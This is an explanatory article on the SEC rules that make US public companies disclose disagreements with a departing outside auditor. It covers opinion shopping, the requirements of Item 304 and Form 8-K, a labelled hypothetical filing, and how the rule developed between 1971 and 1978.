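# Mandatory disclosure of disagreements between companies and their outside auditors

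## Why investors need to know about disputes between a company and its auditor

When a public company in the United States changes its outside auditor, federal securities rules require it to disclose whether the two had disagreed over the accounts. The auditor is the independent accounting firm that examines the company's financial statements and gives an opinion on them. The disclosure requirement exists because the company chooses and pays its auditor, even though most of the people who rely on the audit are outside the company.

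### What an audit is and who relies on it

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, which show what the company owns and owes, what it earned and how cash moved through it. The auditor then checks the statements against a body of standards called generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP. The auditor first studies the company's internal controls, then inspects books and records, observes operations, asks questions and seeks confirmations, according to *All About Auditors* (2002) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates US securities markets. The auditor might, for example, watch a stock count or write to customers to ask whether they owe the sums on the books.

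Auditors work from samples and look for errors large enough to matter, whereas managers know the transactions at first hand. Powers (1985) stressed this difference in *Enforcement and the In-House Professional*, a speech he gave as counsel to an SEC commissioner. The auditor therefore promises reasonable assurance, not a guarantee, that the statements contain no material misstatement.

Shareholders and prospective investors use a company's audited financial statements to decide what it is worth, banks to decide whether to lend to it, and suppliers and other businesses to decide whether to deal with it. None of them can inspect the books themselves, so they depend on the auditor. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the Supreme Court called the auditor a "public watchdog" whose ultimate allegiance is to creditors, stockholders and the investing public. SEC commissioner Peters (1985)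 quoted this passage to an audience of accountants in *The Accounting Profession*.

### The four opinions and the going-concern paragraph

An audit produces a short report to the company's shareholders and board. The report usually contains an unqualified, or "clean," opinion. Under *AS 3101*, a US auditing standard set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the auditor states in a clean opinion that the financial statements "present fairly, in all material respects," the company's financial position and results.

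The PCAOB's *AS 3105* sets out three alternatives. In a qualified opinion, the auditor states that the accounts are fair except for some identified matter. The auditor may have lacked evidence on one point or found a material departure from GAAP. In the standard's sample report, a company has left certain lease obligations off its balance sheet, and the auditor objects and states how much property, debt and earnings would change if the company had included them. In an adverse opinion, which is far more serious, the auditor states that the accounts as a whole do not present the company fairly. The choice between the two depends on how large the misstatement is, how many items it affects and how much those items matter to that business. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion, typically because it could not do enough work to form one. A disclaimer is the normal outcome if the company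 itself severely limited the auditor's work.

A clean opinion can still include a warning. If the auditor has substantial doubt that the company can stay in business, it must add a paragraph saying so, and the opinion is then called a going-concern opinion. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2415*, this assessment covers no more than one year after the date of the financial statements, and the absence of the paragraph should not be taken as assurance that the company will survive. Researchers often use the term "modified opinion" for both opinions that are not clean and clean opinions that include this warning.

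Companies have strong reasons to avoid a modified audit opinion. Rietberg (1988), in the law-review study *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping*, found that a qualified opinion tends to depress the share price, can lower the credit rating and makes it harder to raise money. Managers who hold shares or options lose money themselves. The SEC also would not accept a qualified opinion as satisfying its filing requirements, so a public company almost had to get a clean one. As a result, published qualifications were very rare. Rietberg inferred that in most cases the company and its auditor kept negotiating until the auditor felt able to sign. If that is right, an investor who sees only a clean opinion cannot tell whether it followed a long argument or none at all.

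### The company chooses its own examiner

A company can replace its auditor at any time and for almost any reason. The auditor needs the client's goodwill to keep earning fees, and the client wants a clean opinion above all. But the auditor's professional duty is to people who neither hired it nor pay it.

Several developments in the 1980s made the conflict worse. Accounting firms had begun to undercut one another, and discounts of 30% to 50% were no longer unusual. Rietberg cites Biotech Capital, a small venture-capital company that had been paying $40,000 to $45,000 a year for its audit. It invited bids from four large firms and accepted one of $12,500. Mergers were also reducing the number of clients. In addition, audits brought in consulting work, which was growing faster than auditing. Between 1982 and 1984, the eight largest firms increased their revenue from accounting and auditing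 by 14%, to $3.2 billion, and their revenue from management consulting by 33%, to $830 million. A firm that lost an audit client risked losing the consulting work too, which could be worth more than the audit. Critics who testified to Congress described the audit as a loss leader. Others, including a commission that the accountants' professional body had set up in the 1970s, held that consulting did not harm auditors' independence.

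### What counts as opinion shopping

Regulators worried about an abuse called opinion shopping. In a 1985 request for public comment, which Rietberg quotes, the SEC applied the term to a company that changes accountants to find one willing to interpret GAAP in a way that "frustrates the reporting of the true economic substance of transactions or events". Under this definition, a company that changes auditors and later turns out to have misstated its profits has shopped for an opinion only if it made the change for that purpose. The SEC also implicated the new accountant, who may share in the shopping.

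Most changes of auditor have nothing to do with a dispute. Arthur Bowman, the editor of a trade newsletter on the profession, reported to Congress on interviews with companies that had recently switched. Lower cost was cited by 32%, better service by 29% and the need for a larger firm by 19%, and many companies gave more than one reason. Rietberg calls the search for a cheaper or more competent firm "auditor shopping", to distinguish it from the search for a more pliable one. Peters conceded that ordinary competition explained many of the changes, and Powers conceded that it explained the great majority.

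A company can also give one of these innocent reasons to hide a dispute with its auditor. In Bowman's data, 19% of the changes followed some form of qualified opinion or disclaimer, yet no company gave that as its reason for leaving. Peters read the same newsletter differently and said that some companies openly admitted switching to get a favourable accounting treatment. Both can be true, since a company may admit a disagreement over accounting without mentioning the opinion that resulted from it. But an outsider can learn little from either about a particular company that says it switched because of the fee.

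Rietberg works through a hypothetical case adapted from an accounting journal. A listed manufacturer's research department invents a promising technology. Developing it will take several years of heavy spending before it brings in any money, and that spending will lower reported profits and reflect badly on management. To avoid this, the finance staff propose creating a subsidiary and selling its stock to outside investors. The manufacturer would then advance money to the subsidiary to continue the research, in return for notes it could convert into the subsidiary's stock at any time. It would also dominate the subsidiary's board.

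The manufacturer's reported profit depends on whether it must consolidate the subsidiary, that is, combine the two sets of accounts as if they were one business. The research, the money and the control of the subsidiary are the same either way. Suppose the manufacturer earns $50 million a year before research costs and advances $20 million to the subsidiary, which spends it all. If the manufacturer consolidates, the $20 million is an expense and profit falls to $30 million (a little more if outside investors bear part of the loss). If it doesn't, it records the $20 million as a loan it expects to recover, and profit stays at $50 million.

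The manufacturer's auditor objects that the arrangement puts form over substance and insists on consolidation. The manufacturer asks a second accounting firm, which is willing to keep the two sets of accounts separate. When the first auditor warns that it will qualify its opinion, the manufacturer dismisses it and hires the second firm. Investors receive accounts that show the higher profit, together with a clean opinion, and neither document mentions that another firm examined the same arrangement and refused to approve it.

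Real cases have followed much the same course. SEC commissioner Treadway (1984), in *The Accounting Function Under the Spotlight and Under Pressure*, described two North Carolina savings and loan associations that had bought mortgage-backed certificates and hedged them with Treasury bond futures. When interest rates fell, they lost far more on the futures than they gained on the certificates, and they wanted to spread the loss over future years. Their auditors concluded that the loss had to be recorded at once. Both associations dismissed their auditors and hired the same new firm, whose partners had agreed to the deferral before the firm was hired. One association reported a profit of $248,149 for 1982; recording the full loss would have turned that into a loss of $1,934,940. The SEC obtained restatements from both associations and censured three partners of the new firm, who neither admitted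 nor denied the allegations. Peters added that the new auditors never asked their predecessors why they had disagreed with the associations, although professional standards required them to.

### The defence of second opinions

Accountants made a serious case for letting companies seek second opinions. Accounting standards leave room for judgment, so two competent auditors with the same facts can honestly reach different conclusions, and management is entitled to hear the defensible alternatives. Patients get second opinions from doctors, and companies get them from lawyers, engineers, appraisers and actuaries. In some of those settings, a manager who didn't ask for one might be negligent. Accountants also warned that obstacles to switching would entrench existing auditors, and a firm that has served one client for decades may have become too comfortable to challenge it.

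Rietberg accepts that accounting involves judgment but denies that the judgment is unlimited. GAAP exists so that investors can compare companies with one another and across years, which they can't do if the treatment of a transaction depends on who does the audit. He gives two reasons why the medical comparison fails. First, a patient consults another doctor to find out what is wrong, whereas an opinion shopper already knows the answer it wants and is looking for someone to lend it credibility. Second, a patient bears the consequences of a bad diagnosis, but a company seeking an audit opinion usually knows its own economic position quite well, and its investors and creditors are the ones harmed if the opinion is bad.

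Rietberg's first reason is weaker than it looks, because a company that sincerely believes its auditor has misread a standard also knows the answer it wants. Like a company shopping for a favorable opinion, it consults a second firm, hears agreement and changes auditors, so outsiders cannot tell the two apart by their conduct. Rietberg allows that some shopping of this kind may be legitimate. His second reason holds whether or not the company is honest, because other people will rely on the accounts and it is useful for them to know that a qualified firm objected. The company therefore has a poor claim to keep the objection to itself, although this does not mean that anyone should forbid it to change auditors.

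### Pressure on auditors who keep the client

An auditor may also give way to keep a client. The company may threaten to leave, openly or by implication, or it may not need to, because the auditor knows that a competitor might sign off on the accounts. Powers said that an independent auditor who displeases a client may lose that client. Treadway thought that each instance of opinion shopping encouraged other executives to believe that they had found a lawful way "to bludgeon accountants into submission". If so, a few successful switches can affect many audits at companies that keep their auditors. The SEC also raised the possibility of shopping within a single firm, where a company that dislikes one partner's answer asks for a different partner.

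Counts of auditor changes do not capture this kind of pressure. Rietberg suspected that the recorded cases were a small fraction of the total, but he argued from incentives, without measurements. Auditors also have reasons to resist pressure, including their reputation, investor lawsuits and SEC discipline. He thought these were too weak in disputed cases, largely because an auditor who has bent a vague standard can usually defend the result as a permissible reading.

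If investors come to doubt audit opinions in general, they pay less for all companies' shares and lenders charge more interest, so honest companies face higher financing costs because of the conduct of others. Treadway warned that even the perception of widespread opinion shopping would damage confidence, whether or not companies got the opinions they wanted. These effects are plausible, though neither he nor Rietberg estimated their size.

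Reformers in the 1980s proposed some drastic remedies. They suggested limiting how often a company could change auditors, or requiring it to show a business reason for the change. They also suggested having a federal clearinghouse assign and pay auditors, or replacing private firms with government auditors. Rietberg preferred inquiry centres, directed by the SEC, that would help settle the proper treatment of a disputed transaction, so that a company would gain nothing by changing firms. He had little faith in disclosure because, he argued, it does not settle who was right, and the stigma gives both sides a reason to deny that they disagreed.

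A company is free to change its auditor, but under SEC rules it must then disclose any serious disagreement from the previous two fiscal years. The former auditor can dispute the company's account in a letter, which the company must file publicly. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* describes a change of auditor as "sometimes, but not always, a cause for concern", and the disclosure is meant to help investors tell which changes are.

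## What Item 304 and Form 8-K require when an auditor leaves

Two SEC rules require companies to report a change of auditor. Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form on which companies announce important events between their regular reports, specifies which events trigger a report and when it is due. Item 304 of Regulation S-K, which lists what companies must disclose outside their financial statements, specifies what the report must contain. Both rules call the auditor the "accountant" and the company the "registrant". Chan Robles, an online law library, reproduces the text of Item 304 with five instructions on how to apply it. CustomsMobile's *Financial Information*, a listing of the regulations current to February 2026, shows the item still in force.

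### Which changes a company must report

A company must file a report when its auditor resigns, declines to stand for re-election after the current audit, or is dismissed. The same applies to the auditor of a significant subsidiary if the main auditor stated in its own report that it relied on that firm. The company must also report hiring the replacement, which is a separate event. It can report both events on one form if they occur close together, according to *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a checklist from the law firm Cooley.

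The company has four business days to file. Under the instructions to the SEC's *Form 8-K*, if the event falls on a weekend or holiday, the next business day counts as the first, so a Saturday resignation must be reported by Thursday. The company cannot wait until its next quarterly or annual report to disclose the change, according to the SEC staff interpretations in *Changes in Registrant’s Certifying Accountant* (2008).

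SEC staff have also addressed what counts as a change of auditor. Under the SEC's *Changes in Registrant's Certifying Accountant* (2011), switching to another firm in the same network counts as a change if the new firm is a separate legal entity with its own PCAOB registration. If the auditor merges with another firm, whether that counts as a change depends partly on how the two firms structured the merger. In a reverse acquisition, a private business takes over a listed company, often an empty shell, and the private business's accounts continue as those of the listed company. The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) treats such a deal as a change of auditor unless the same firm audited both parties.

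Some Item 4.01 filings have nothing to do with anyone's view of the accounts. But a company that gets a new partner from the same firm does not have to file one, so the rule does not cover the shopping between partners that worried the SEC in the 1980s.

### The facts of the departure

The company must first state whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for re-election or was dismissed, and give the date. Cooley warns against phrases such as "parted ways", which would hide who ended the relationship.

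The company must also state whether the auditor's report on the accounts for either of the past two years contained an adverse opinion or a disclaimer, or a qualification or modification over uncertainty, audit scope or accounting principles. If so, the company must describe it. Because qualified and adverse opinions are rare, the modification most likely to appear is a going-concern paragraph. In the SEC's *Changes in and Disagreements with Accountants on Accounting and Financial Disclosure* (2011), staff confirmed that such a paragraph counts as a modification.

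Some companies also get a separate auditor's report on their internal controls, the procedures that keep their records reliable. If the auditor gives an adverse opinion in that report, the company must disclose it later in the filing, as one of the warnings the rule calls reportable events. This part of the filing covers only reports on the financial statements.

The company then states whether its audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, recommended or approved the change. A company without an audit committee states whether the full board did. Readers can tell from this whether managers replaced the auditor on their own.

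### What counts as a disagreement

Under Item 304, a disagreement must concern accounting principles or practices, disclosure in the financial statements, or the scope or procedure of the audit. A dispute over whether to record a sale this year could qualify, as could one over whether the notes should disclose a lawsuit or whether the auditor may inspect a warehouse. A dispute about fees does not qualify unless it becomes a dispute about how much work the auditor may do.

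Disclosure also depends on whether the auditor would have mentioned the subject in its report if the two sides had never settled the difference to the auditor's satisfaction. If it would have, the company must disclose the disagreement. If the auditor would have signed the same report anyway, the company need not disclose it. The company has to make this judgment about the auditor's report before the auditor gives its own view.

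Because its test is hypothetical, the rule covers disagreements whether or not they were resolved to the auditor's satisfaction, and its text expressly includes both. A rule limited to unresolved disputes would cover very few, since companies and auditors usually settle them before the report is due. A company that gave in this year may also look for a more pliable auditor before the same question comes up again. Cooley's short description of "disagreement" mentions only unresolved differences, so a company that relied on it alone could leave out disputes it has to report.

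Only disagreements at the "decision-making level" count, meaning those between the people at the company responsible for presenting the financial statements and the people at the accounting firm responsible for the audit report. An argument between a junior auditor and a bookkeeper is excluded unless their superiors take it up. An objection from a specialist inside the accounting firm also seems to be excluded if the partner in charge overrules it before it reaches the client. An oral objection from the partner in charge, or someone that partner designates, is generally enough.

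Under the instructions to Item 304, companies should interpret "disagreement" broadly, and a difference of opinion counts even if the company and the auditor never argued. The one exception is an initial difference that arose from incomplete facts or preliminary information and disappeared once the auditor learned more. Suppose an auditor believes that a sale took place in January, but the company produces a delivery note from December and the auditor agrees that the sale belongs in the earlier year. The company does not have to disclose that difference. If the company has no delivery note and moves the sale to January because the auditor insists, this counts as a disagreement, provided that the amount was large enough to affect the auditor's report.

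This exception gives companies some room to avoid disclosure. Long discussions usually turn up a few new facts, so a company that backed down can claim that those facts settled the matter. An auditor that wants to avoid a public dispute has little reason to contradict it.

The company must look back over its two most recent fiscal years and the months since. In *Changes in and Disagreements with Accountants on Accounting and Financial Disclosure* (2008), SEC staff took the position that this period runs back from the auditor's departure. They added in 2011 that it includes every day up to the departure, not just the time through the last full quarter. Otherwise a company could have left out a disagreement from the auditor's final weeks, when one might be expected.

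For each disagreement, the company must describe the subject and state whether the audit committee or the board discussed it with the auditor. It must also state whether it has authorised the old auditor to answer the new auditor's questions about the matter fully and, if not, explain the limits. This requirement exposes a company that tells the old auditor to keep quiet, but it cannot make the new auditor ask questions. In the savings and loan cases that Peters described, the new auditors never asked. A company that had no disagreements must state that too.

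A rule reproduced by PwC requires futures firms to report disagreements with a departing auditor and defines those disagreements in almost the same words as Item 304, though it gives firms 15 business days to report. It also covers disagreements about compliance with the futures regulator's own rules.

### Four warnings that count without a dispute

An auditor may raise a serious problem to which the company offers no objection. There is then no difference of opinion, but the company must still disclose four kinds of warning, called reportable events:

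1. The auditor told the company that it lacked the internal controls needed to produce reliable financial statements.
2. The auditor told the company that, because of something it had learned, it could no longer rely on what managers told it or was unwilling to be associated with their financial statements.
3. The auditor told the company that it needed to expand the audit significantly, or that it had found information which, on further investigation, might undermine the accounts, an earlier audit report or its trust in management. It then did not do the extra work, because it left or for some other reason.
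4. The auditor told the company that it had found information which it had concluded did materially affect the reliability of the accounts or of an earlier audit report, and the issue was still unresolved when it left.

A company that dismisses its auditor in the middle of an inquiry must disclose the unfinished inquiry, even if the auditor had not yet proved anything. It must give the same details as for a disagreement, including whether the old auditor may speak freely to the new one. If the company disputed the auditor's warning, it needs to report the matter only once, as a disagreement.

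Modern auditing standards grade control problems by severity, and the SEC staff apply that scale to the first kind of warning. A "material weakness" means there is a reasonable possibility that a material error will get through, and a company must report any that its auditor identified. A "significant deficiency" is less serious and does not have to be reported by itself, but if it led the auditor to ask for a much larger audit, that request may have to be disclosed. A company must disclose a material weakness even if it fixed the problem before the auditor left. The disclosure may also prompt questions about how much money each weakness involved, when the event occurred and whether the company will restate earlier accounts, as in a sample comment in PwC's collection of SEC material.

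A company with no reportable events can leave the subject out. This makes the rule weaker than the one for disagreements, where a company that denies having had any has made a statement that the old auditor can call false. If the company keeps silent about a warning, the auditor can still protest, but it can't point to a false statement.

### Advice from the incoming auditor

When the company names its new auditor, it must also disclose certain advice that auditor gave before being hired. The requirement covers the two most recent fiscal years and the months up to the engagement. This part of the rule is aimed most directly at opinion shopping.

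The first kind of advice concerns how accounting principles apply to a specific completed or proposed transaction, or what type of opinion the firm might give on the accounts. Such a consultation counts only if the firm gave a written report, or gave oral advice that it concluded was an important factor in the company's decision. The new auditor, which has just won the client, therefore judges whether its own oral advice was important. Consultations about the subject of a disagreement or reportable event with the old auditor count without meeting these conditions.

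In either case, the company must identify the issue, briefly describe the new auditor's views and file any written advice as an exhibit. It must also state whether it consulted the old auditor on the same issue and, if so, summarise the old auditor's views, so that readers can compare the two opinions. The company must let the new auditor review the disclosure before filing, and the new auditor can write its own letter to add information or object.

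The company must report advice only from the firm it hires. If it asks five accounting firms about a transaction and hires the only one that approves of its accounting treatment, it must report that firm's advice. It does not have to disclose the other four opinions, although they might be more useful to investors.

### The former auditor's letter

The company must give its former auditor a copy of the disclosure by the day it files it with the SEC. It must also ask the auditor for a letter, addressed to the SEC, stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's statements and, if not, where it disagrees. The company files this letter as an exhibit, so the public can read it.

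If the auditor's letter is not ready in time, the company must ask for it promptly enough to file it within ten business days of the original report. The company must file the letter within two business days of receiving it, even if the ten days have not run out. The auditor may first send an interim letter that identifies its main concerns and says a fuller one will follow, and the two-day limit applies to that letter too. Under the SEC's manual, a company that later amends its disclosure must get an updated letter on the new version.

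Under Item 304, the company must ask the auditor for the letter, but the auditor need not write it. If the auditor refuses, the company must disclose the refusal in its Form 8-K or in an amendment. Investors then learn from the disclosure that the auditor has not confirmed the company's account, but not the reason.

A company may have to repeat the disclosure in its proxy statement, the document that shareholders receive before they vote at a meeting, but it generally does not have to repeat it in its annual report. Cooley advises companies to include it in the proxy statement for at least two years. In place of the letter, either auditor may submit a comment for the proxy statement, ordinarily of no more than 200 words, if it considers the company's account "incorrect or incomplete".

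### When the company uses the treatment its old auditor opposed

Item 304(b) requires further disclosure if a company changes auditors after a disagreement or reportable event and then accounts for similar transactions in a way that the old auditor apparently would not have accepted. The rule covers material transactions in the fiscal year of the change or the one after. The company must describe the original disagreement or event, even if it has already disclosed it, and state how the old auditor's method would have changed the financial statements. These disclosures are not required if a later accounting standard has ruled out that method.

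This paragraph requires a figure for the dispute's effect on the accounts, so even investors who cannot judge the technical argument can see how much of the reported profit depends on its outcome. However, the duty covers only two fiscal years of transactions, and a company may use the disputed treatment for much longer.

### An invented filing, from dismissal to letter

Rietberg's manufacturer shows how the paragraphs fit together. It moved its research costs into a subsidiary and changed auditors to avoid combining the two sets of accounts. In this example, the company is Marlow, its old auditor is Firth, its new auditor is Dane, and Marlow's fiscal year ends on December 31.

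In spring 2026 Marlow creates the subsidiary, Marlow Research, and advances it $10 million. In July Marlow asks Dane whether it must consolidate the subsidiary, and Dane replies in writing that it need not. On September 2 Firth's partner tells Marlow's finance chief that Firth will qualify its opinion unless Marlow consolidates. Marlow dismisses Firth on Thursday, September 10, and engages Dane on Monday, September 14.

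The report on the dismissal is due on Wednesday, September 16, and the report on the engagement is due on Friday, September 18. Marlow reports both events on one Form 8-K, gives Dane a draft to review, and files the form on September 16. It sends Firth a copy the same day.

| Paragraph of Item 304 | What Marlow writes |
|---|---|
| (a)(1)(i), manner and date | On September 10, 2026, the company dismissed Firth. |
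| (a)(1)(ii), past opinions | Firth's reports for 2024 and 2025 contained no adverse opinion, disclaimer, qualification or modification. |
| (a)(1)(iii), approval | The audit committee approved the change. |
| (a)(1)(iv), disagreements | In 2024, 2025 and the period to September 10, 2026, the company had one disagreement with Firth. Firth believed that the company had to consolidate Marlow Research, and the company did not. |
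| (a)(1)(iv)(B), discussion | The audit committee discussed the subject with Firth. |
| (a)(1)(iv)(C), access | The company has authorised Firth to answer Dane's questions fully. |
| (a)(1)(v), reportable events | Nothing, because there were none apart from the disagreement. |
| (a)(2), new auditor | On September 14, 2026, the company engaged Dane. |
| (a)(2)(A) to (C), consultation | In July 2026 the company consulted Dane on the same question. Dane advised that consolidation was unnecessary, and its written advice is an exhibit. Firth, which the company also consulted, held that consolidation was necessary. |
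| (a)(3), letter | The company has asked Firth for a letter and will file it by amendment. |

Marlow must ask for the letter in time to file it by September 30, ten business days after the report. Suppose the letter arrives on Tuesday, September 22. Firth agrees with every statement except the one that it discussed the subject with the audit committee. Firth says it spoke only with the finance chief. Marlow must file the letter, including this correction, by Thursday, September 24. If Marlow then amends its own account of the discussion, it needs an updated letter from Firth.

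After the change, Marlow advances the subsidiary another $10 million. Marlow's annual report for 2026 shows a profit of $50 million, with a clean opinion from Dane. Under Item 304(b), the company must also describe the disagreement and state that profit would have been about $30 million if it had followed Firth's method. It would have to make a similar disclosure for further advances in 2027, but not in 2028.

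Most filings report no disagreements or reportable events. PLI, a legal-education organisation, reproduces an ordinary example from September 2008, in which a company reported that it had engaged PwC and had not consulted the firm on any of the matters in the rule. The filing disclosed no disagreements or reportable events. The company then repeated the disclosure in its annual report, which PLI considers a mistake.

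### What the filing leaves out

Item 304 requires a company to disclose how and when its auditor left, but not why. Marlow could report that it dismissed its auditor without giving a reason, and leave readers to connect the dismissal with the disagreement. The SEC's 2008 interpretation refers to the company's statements "concerning the reasons for the change", but the rule itself does not require them. Staff have made one practical exception. If the auditor left because the PCAOB revoked its registration, the company must disclose the revocation, since readers could not otherwise make sense of the departure.

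Disputes in which the auditor keeps the client usually stay private, because Item 304 applies only when a company changes auditors. The auditor must report such disputes to the audit committee, but shareholders do not receive these reports. Under an auditing standard quoted in *Financial Reporting* (2023), a post on a corporate-law site, the auditor should tell the committee about any disagreement with management that could be significant to the accounts or the audit report, "whether or not satisfactorily resolved". An SEC rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Communication with audit committees* also requires the auditor to report to the committee before the company files the audit report.

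Two companies can have the same argument with their auditors, and only the one that changes auditors has to reveal it. If an auditor gives in because the client has threatened to leave, the client stays and has nothing to file. Item 304 gives the client a reason not to carry out the threat, which may make the threat less credible, but it does not require anyone to disclose that the client made it.

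A dispute can still become public if the auditor stays. The auditor can modify its opinion, or it can tell the company to act to stop investors relying on an audit report it has already issued. In the second case, the company must file a separate notice under Item 4.02(b) of Form 8-K that identifies the accounts in question and describes what the auditor told it. The SEC's manual requires the company to ask the auditor for a letter here too. But this procedure covers only published accounts, so it will not reveal a disagreement that ended before publication.

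### What the auditor must report on its own account

Separate rules require auditors to notify others when an engagement ends, so the SEC need not depend entirely on the company. *Report of Changes in Independent Accountants*, by the SEC's inspector general (Stachnik, 2003), describes the accountants' professional body's requirement that auditors write to both the former client and the SEC's chief accountant. Under the PCAOB's *Form 3 Reportable Events*, accounting firms have 30 days to report certain events, including some resignations and dismissals. They must also report withdrawing an audit report if the client failed to make the required disclosure.

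Congress created a stronger duty in 1995, when it added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act. The section covers illegal acts by the client and applies whether or not the auditor leaves. The SEC (1996) set out the steps when it proposed rules to implement the section. An auditor that finds signs of an illegal act, however small, must determine whether one is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts. The auditor must also inform management as soon as practicable and make sure that the board knows.

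The auditor must report its conclusions to the board if it finds that the act has a material effect on the accounts, that the company has not taken timely and appropriate steps to remedy it, and that this failure can reasonably be expected to force the auditor to depart from its standard report or resign. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor does not receive the copy by then, it must send its own report to the SEC by the end of the next business day, even if it resigns. For example, if the auditor reports to the board on Monday, the board's deadline is Tuesday and the auditor's is Wednesday.

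The law also protects auditors from private lawsuits over the findings in their reports to the SEC, and it allows the SEC to fine an auditor that willfully fails to report.

These reports are confidential. Rule 10A-1, as FindLaw reproduces it, treats them as investigative records that the SEC need not release under the Freedom of Information Act. The SEC had argued that early publication could disrupt an investigation, prejudice a fair trial or expose a confidential source. A company that has notified the SEC under Section 10A must still file its Form 8-K if the auditor leaves, and the auditor's confidential report does not replace its public letter. The SEC expected the private reports to improve the public filings. This seems plausible because a company that describes an auditor's departure as routine runs a greater risk if the SEC already has the auditor's report.

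Auditors and boards seldom use the procedure. The SEC receives fewer than ten such reports a year, according to PRIA's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities*, a summary of an official notice. This could be because companies usually correct illegal acts once their auditors object, or because auditors rarely reach all three conclusions.

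## How the rule was written, and what other countries chose

The SEC first made companies report a change of auditor in 1971. It revised the requirement several times over the next 17 years, often because companies had found ways to comply without telling investors much. The releases explaining these revisions, and letters and memos from the SEC's files, record what its staff thought was going wrong. They are better evidence of how companies avoided disclosure than of how many did, because they mostly describe individual filings that had troubled the staff.

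### The first rule and its gaps

In May 1971 the SEC proposed that a company changing auditors should state its reasons, and that the old auditor should give its own understanding of them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main professional body, objected that reasons are subjective and could hide the problem that interested the SEC. It suggested asking about disagreements instead, and keeping the letters about them out of the public file. The SEC agreed to ask about disagreements but refused to keep the letters out of the public file, according to *An Empirical Examination of Certain Aspects of Auditor Changes* (McConnell, 1981), a dissertation that follows the rule through its first decade.

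There is a good argument for that choice. Only the company knows its reasons for changing auditors, but both sides took part in any disagreement, so the auditor can check what the company says about it. The drawback is that a company can report an auditor's departure accurately without giving the cause.

Under the 1971 rule, a company that hired a new auditor had to file a letter saying whether it had disagreed with the old one in the previous 18 months. The rule did not define a disagreement or require the company to describe one. Some companies said only that disagreements existed, and others said that there were no unresolved ones. First Executive Corporation reported none in March 1973, although its former auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, listed four unresolved accounting issues. State Savings and Loan said in July 1974 that it had had no disagreements, but described some in the next two paragraphs.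 It said it did not consider them the kind that the form required it to report, but its former auditor disputed this.

A company could also wait out the 18 months, as Cerro Corporation nearly did. Coopers & Lybrand had insisted that Cerro cut its 1971 earnings from a preliminary $8.5 million to $2.8 million. Cerro waited 17 months and then dismissed the firm, which had audited it for 36 years. The resulting 16-page filing covered eight areas of dispute. If Cerro had waited another month, it would not have had to report any of them. The 18-month period also ended when the company hired the new auditor, not when the old one left, and SEC staff often found a year or more between the two events.

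Even so, the filings were useful to the SEC. Its chief accountant, John C. Burton, said in late 1973 that they had often been the first warning of serious trouble at a company. One from U.S. Financial led to an investigation and court action against the company and its auditors. Others came from computer-leasing companies in 1972, after new IBM machines had raised doubts about the value of older ones. These companies had apparently dismissed their auditors to avoid qualified opinions.

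### The releases of 1974, 1976 and 1978

Burton wanted a much stronger rule. Seamons (1974), in *Disclosure of Auditor-Client Relationships*, an internal memo to an SEC commissioner, said openly that the proposals were meant to give auditors more leverage over management. Burton readily admitted that most of the proposals concerned substance, not disclosure. This troubled staff in the SEC division that deals with company filings, who asked whether it was the agency's job to shape the relationship between auditors and their clients.

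One of Burton's proposals was aimed at companies that win an accounting dispute by changing auditors. If such a company later had transactions similar to the disputed one, it would have to show in a footnote to its accounts what the old auditor's method would have produced. Seamons at first thought this would confuse investors. Burton replied that a company that changes auditors after a dispute usually wants the new firm's lower standard, and that the footnote would stop it from benefiting. He expected the requirement to act as a deterrent and to apply only in isolated cases.

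Another proposal would have required the new auditor to state in a filing whether it had read the company's reports on the change and discussed them fully with the old auditor. The division objected that the old auditor had no duty to say anything, and Burton himself had been refused when he tried to talk to former auditors. The SEC's final rules, as McConnell reproduces them, do not include this requirement.

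The SEC adopted most of the rest in December 1974 as Accounting Series Release 165, one of its numbered statements of accounting policy. A company now had to report as soon as the old auditor left, whether or not it had hired another. It had to describe each disagreement from the past two fiscal years, including those settled to the auditor's satisfaction. It also had to disclose any qualified or adverse opinion from the past two years. The SEC told companies to interpret "disagreement" broadly and gave two examples, an auditor's warning about internal controls and an auditor's loss of trust in managers. Both reappeared in 1988 as reportable events.

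Stanley Weiss, a former partner in an accounting firm, thought the new rules would expose auditors to lawsuits. He imagined the old and new auditors sitting at the same table at a shareholder meeting, and a shareholder concluding that one of them must be wrong and suing everyone. He also doubted the footnote was worth its cost. If a company and its old auditor had disagreed over how to value inventory, the company might have to revalue all of it by a second method just to disclose the difference.

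Release 165 had gone further than this footnote by requiring companies to mention past disagreements in their accounts even if they had followed the old auditor's method ever since. Objectors pointed out that most disagreements ended that way, so routine notices would bury the few that mattered. In April 1976, the SEC's Release 194 limited the footnote to companies whose new auditor had accepted what the old one had refused. Rietberg describes this as watering down the rule. That seems too harsh, because the SEC left the Form 8-K report unchanged and kept the disclosure Burton had cared about most, which is still in Item 304(b).

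In September 1977 the SEC tried again to make companies give their reasons for changing auditors, and again most of the comments were hostile. The AICPA predicted that companies would use stock phrases such as "need for a fresh look". New York City's bar association feared that auditors would become more compliant if a client could question their competence in a public report. One commissioner, Irving Pollack, conceded that this was a time "when your wisdom and your judgment tell you not to push". In Release 247, issued in May 1978, the SEC only encouraged companies to give reasons, but it required them to say whether the audit committee or the board had approved the change.

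The SEC thought giving reasons was especially appropriate where the two sides had already quarrelled in public. McConnell takes this as a reference to Gulf Oil and Price Waterhouse. The SEC had revealed that Gulf had made political payments of more than $10 million from a secret fund, and Gulf's shareholders had sued its directors and auditors. Representatives of the Gulf side asked Price Waterhouse to contribute to a settlement, first $2 million and eventually only $50,000. The firm refused every time because paying anything would imply that it had done wrong. Gulf dropped the firm in December 1977, after 46 years. Neither side reported a disagreement, and technically neither had to, since they had fallen out over a lawsuit and not the accounts. At the SEC's prompting, Gulf later amended its filing to report a dispute about its tax liabilities.

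The SEC also warned in Release 247 that some companies had come to treat the disclosure as a formality, reporting no disagreements when their former auditors' letters described some. McConnell tested this complaint on filings from 1974 to 1978. In 40% of the auditor changes that involved a disagreement, the old auditor had "clarified" what the company said, so companies' disclosures often needed correcting or completing. But he found no sign of the deterioration in reporting that the SEC claimed.

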